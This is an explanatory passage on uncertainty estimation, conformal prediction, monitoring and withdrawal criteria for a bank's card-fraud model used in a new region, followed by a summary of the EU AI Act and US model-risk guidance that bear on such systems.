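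The choice becomes less clear when some errors matter much more than others. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compared ten referral rules on a clinical task with rare but critical classes. The best rule for avoiding missed critical cases used epistemic uncertainty about those classes alone. Its average miss rate across referral rates was 0.285, compared with 0.436 for mutual information over all classes and more than 0.6 for rules based on plain variance. For errors of any kind, entropy did slightly better, with 0.127 against 0.143. Plain variance did badly because of the problem with rare classes described earlier.

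When the entropy rule referred a fifth of all cases, it referred 42% of the critical ones, which the paper counts as a drawback. For the bank, this would be an advantage, since investigators usually catch the frauds they review. The bank should therefore judge a rule by the total cost of missed frauds, unnecessary reviews and delayed customers.

For everyday decisions, the bank can use expected cost to decide which payments to refer to its investigators. If more payments exceed the threshold than the investigators can handle, they should start with those where a review would save the most money. The bank should still reserve some of their time for the unfamiliar payments and the random sample recommended earlier.

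Epistemic uncertainty deserves more weight when one decision covers many future payments. Tax and colleagues describe systems that give some customers a permanent trusted status, so that the company never blocks them. A low average score isn't enough to justify this status if the models disagree, because a criminal who gets it by mistake can use it repeatedly.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single probability with a set of plausible labels. For a payment, the set can be "legitimate", "fraud", both or neither. It works with any classifier, and its guarantee doesn't depend on whether the probabilities are accurate. The version that suits rare fraud treats each class separately:

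1. The bank sets aside labelled payments that it hasn't used for training. It gives each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label, so a fraud to which the model gave a 4% risk gets 0.96.
2. It sorts the scores of the frauds. With 99 frauds and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest score, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this cut-off is 0.996.
3. For a new payment, it includes "fraud" in the set if the corresponding score is at most 0.996, which means a fraud risk of at least 0.4%.
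4. It does the same for "legitimate". With 9,999 honest payments and a target of 99%, it takes the 9,900th smallest score. If this is 0.03, the set includes "legitimate" whenever the fraud risk is at most 3%.

Payments with a risk below 0.4% then get only the label "legitimate", those between 0.4% and 3% get both labels, and those above 3% get only "fraud".

The guarantee assumes that a new fraud comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains "fraud". A poor model still meets the target, but its sets often contain both labels.

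This is an average over all frauds, so the sets could include "fraud" for every fraudulent gift-card payment but for few of the fraudulent payments at phone resellers. A version that doesn't treat the classes separately would be useless here, because in A it could meet its target with sets that never contain "fraud".

### When the guarantee fails in another region

Under pure label shift, cut-offs set separately for each class remain valid in B, because the frauds there look like those in A. Other shifts can break this guarantee. If half the frauds in B are small payments at petrol stations that the model scores as safe, the prediction sets will include "fraud" for only about 45% of frauds instead of 90%. The benchmark by Lawal and colleagues described earlier found a loss of about this size for numerical predictions.

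In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) proposed correcting for covariate shift by weighting each held-out case by how much more common that kind of case is in the new region. Suppose the nine highest scores among 99 held-out frauds all came from payments to phone resellers. The ordinary cut-off, the 90th smallest score, excludes all nine. If payments to phone resellers are ten times as common in B and everything else is unchanged, about half of B's frauds happen there, and prediction sets that use the ordinary cut-off will miss most of them.

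With the repair, the nine frauds get a weight of 10 and the other 90 a weight of 1. To score a new payment at a phone reseller, the bank also adds that payment's own weight of 10, as though its score were infinitely high. The total is 190, and 90% of this is 171. The 90 frauds with weight 1 and eight of the nine with weight 10 add up to only 170, so the cut-off rises to the highest of the 99 scores. The sets now include "fraud" for nearly all frauds at phone resellers, but also for many more legitimate payments.

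If the new payment's own weight is more than a tenth of the total, the cut-off becomes infinite and the set always includes "fraud". This is reasonable for a payment that the home data hardly cover. But the proof assumes the weights are correct, and the bank can only estimate them. Like reweighting the training data, the repair can't help with wallet top-ups or concept shift.

Later research covers other kinds of change. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas derive weights that correct for a changed class rate. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2023), Barber, Candès and colleagues prove a limit on how much coverage can fall, but the limit depends on how far the populations differ, which the bank doesn't know before it has labels. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021),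 Gibbs and Candès adjust the target after each outcome, widening the sets after a miss and narrowing them after a success. The long-run share of correct sets then approaches the original target, whatever the change. The bank could only make these adjustments weeks late, when the chargebacks arrive, and it would have no outcomes for blocked payments.

### What a prediction set leaves out

A prediction set doesn't show whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. A gift-card payment and a phone-reseller payment with the same score get the same set, although the bank has a thousand times as much data on gift cards. If the model happens to give wallet top-ups a risk of 0.1%, their sets contain only "legitimate", even though the bank has no data on top-ups.

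A set with one label can also be misunderstood. With the cut-offs above, a payment with a 10% risk of fraud gets only the label "fraud", although nine in ten such payments are legitimate. The method guarantees that no more than about 1% of legitimate payments will be missing the label "legitimate", but most payments labelled only "fraud" may still be legitimate.

The sets are therefore a doubtful basis for referral here. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) refers a case to a person when its set contains more than one label. Under that rule, the bank would refer payments with a risk between 0.4% and 3% but leave a gift-card payment with a 10% risk to the model. The method also chooses the expert who is best at distinguishing the labels still in the set, which is useful when there are many classes. With only two classes, a set with both labels rules nothing out, so the bank would choose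 its best investigator overall.

### Three separate alarms

After launch, the bank should monitor inputs, calibration and outcomes separately, because each responds to different problems and at a different speed.

| Alarm | What the bank compares | Delay | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Recent features with those from the trial | Minutes to days | A broken field, a new kind of merchant |
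| Calibration | Predicted and observed numbers of frauds | Weeks | A new fraud rate, concept shift |
| Outcomes | Losses, missed frauds and blocked honest customers with agreed limits | Weeks | Any of these, or mistakes by investigators |

For the input alarm, Tax and colleagues describe simple checks, such as whether any age is negative or a feature has the same value in every record. They warn that a change in a field's meaning can look like a change in customers' behaviour. If another team makes the age field optional, the bank should repair its data, while a real change in behaviour may require a new model. Their 2021 review found no reliable way to tell the two apart automatically, so someone has to look into each alarm.

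The bank can use the aleatoric uncertainty to decide how large a calibration error to tolerate. Suppose it approves 2,000 payments with an average fraud risk of 3%. It should expect 60 frauds, with a standard deviation of about 8, so an alarm set at 83 frauds would rarely go off by chance. If only half the chargebacks have arrived, it should expect 30 frauds and set the alarm at 46. Because frauds on one stolen card are not independent, the bank should count stolen cards instead of frauds or set a higher limit.

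Tax and colleagues report that fraudsters tend to repeat attacks that work and drop those that don't, which changes the data gradually, whereas a new version of a website changes it all at once. Fraudsters also retry old methods to see whether the bank still detects them, so the bank shouldn't delete old kinds of fraud from its training data just because they have become rare. Changes to the bank's own systems can also shift the data. For example, a better model for checking logins will stop some criminals before they reach the payment page, which changes the mix of fraud that the payment model receives.

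When investigators discover a new attack, they can use a temporary rule to catch it until the model has learned to recognise it. The bank can also learn faster by training two models, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues proposed in 2015. One uses the investigators' quick verdicts, and the other uses chargebacks, which arrive later.

### Letting some payments through

To avoid biased labels, the bank has to keep approving a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block. In the earlier example, a 1% sample of the blocked gift-card payments included about 18 frauds, which would cost about 3,600 euros at 200 euros each.

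The bank should make the random choice once per card. If it chose again for every payment, a thief who tried the same card 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one payment through. The bank can also cap each approved payment, but it would then learn nothing about fraud above the cap.

A purely random sample of blocked payments is easy to analyse but costly. Tax and colleagues describe methods that get more useful labels for the same money by approving more payments where the expected cost is low or the model is uncertain. As with its other labels, the bank still has to give every kind of blocked payment some chance of being approved and record that chance.

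### When to withdraw the model

The bank should decide before launch what would make it stop using the model. Otherwise, the people who built it may explain away each bad result. For the invented bank, the conditions might be these:

- If a field that the model relies on breaks, the model stops making decisions immediately.
- If the number of frauds among one kind of payment exceeds the alarm limit twice in a row, the model may no longer approve that kind automatically.
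- If the confidence interval for the detection rate falls entirely below the rate of a simple local rule with the same number of alerts, the bank withdraws the whole model.
- If nobody has audited a kind of payment within an agreed period, its automatic approvals end, even if no alarm has gone off.

Tax and colleagues advise companies to be able to return quickly to an earlier version of a model. In B, the earlier version is A's unadapted model, which may be no safer, so the bank should instead keep its simple local rule ready, along with enough investigators for the additional reviews. It can keep running the withdrawn model in shadow mode to find out whether a repair has worked.

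### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has a rule that directly addresses moving a system between regions, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text in force since 27 July 2026. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also take into account the particular features of the geographical setting where people will use the system. Developers must identify gaps in the data and examine possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when a model blocks payments.

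Recital 122 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, adds that the authorities should presume a system complies with the relevant requirement if its developer has trained and tested it on data that reflect this setting. A high-risk system trained only in A and used in B would not qualify for that presumption, even if its developer had tested it in B.

A card-fraud model is probably exempt from the Act's high-risk category. Point 5(b) of Annex III, quoted in Glacis' *Annex III Classification*, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". But the exception doesn't cover every system that looks for fraud. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a high-risk system that flags possible fraud in applications for public benefits. It is high-risk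 even though a person examines every flagged application, because a flag can delay or prevent payment. If the invented bank used its fraud scores to decide who gets a loan, it would probably lose the exemption.

The EU AI Act's rules for developers of high-risk systems under Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance.

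### What US bank regulators advise

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Several passages in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, apply to moving a model between countries, although the guidance doesn't mention such moves. Even a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. A bank that extends a model beyond its original application should consider further analysis of the new use and review its controls. It should normally validate a model before first use, and if an urgent need prevents this, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

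The agencies also recommend comparing predictions with real outcomes, monitoring changes in customers and markets, and having independent experts who can challenge a model and get it changed. They advise banks to consider the combined risk of models that depend on the same data, as the members of an ensemble trained entirely in A do.

The guidance is not binding. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with assets above $30 billion. It covers conventional machine-learning models like the one in the example, but excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple fixed rules. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the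 Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies. The guidance sets no sample size, error limit or method for estimating uncertainty, so a bank has to choose and justify its own.
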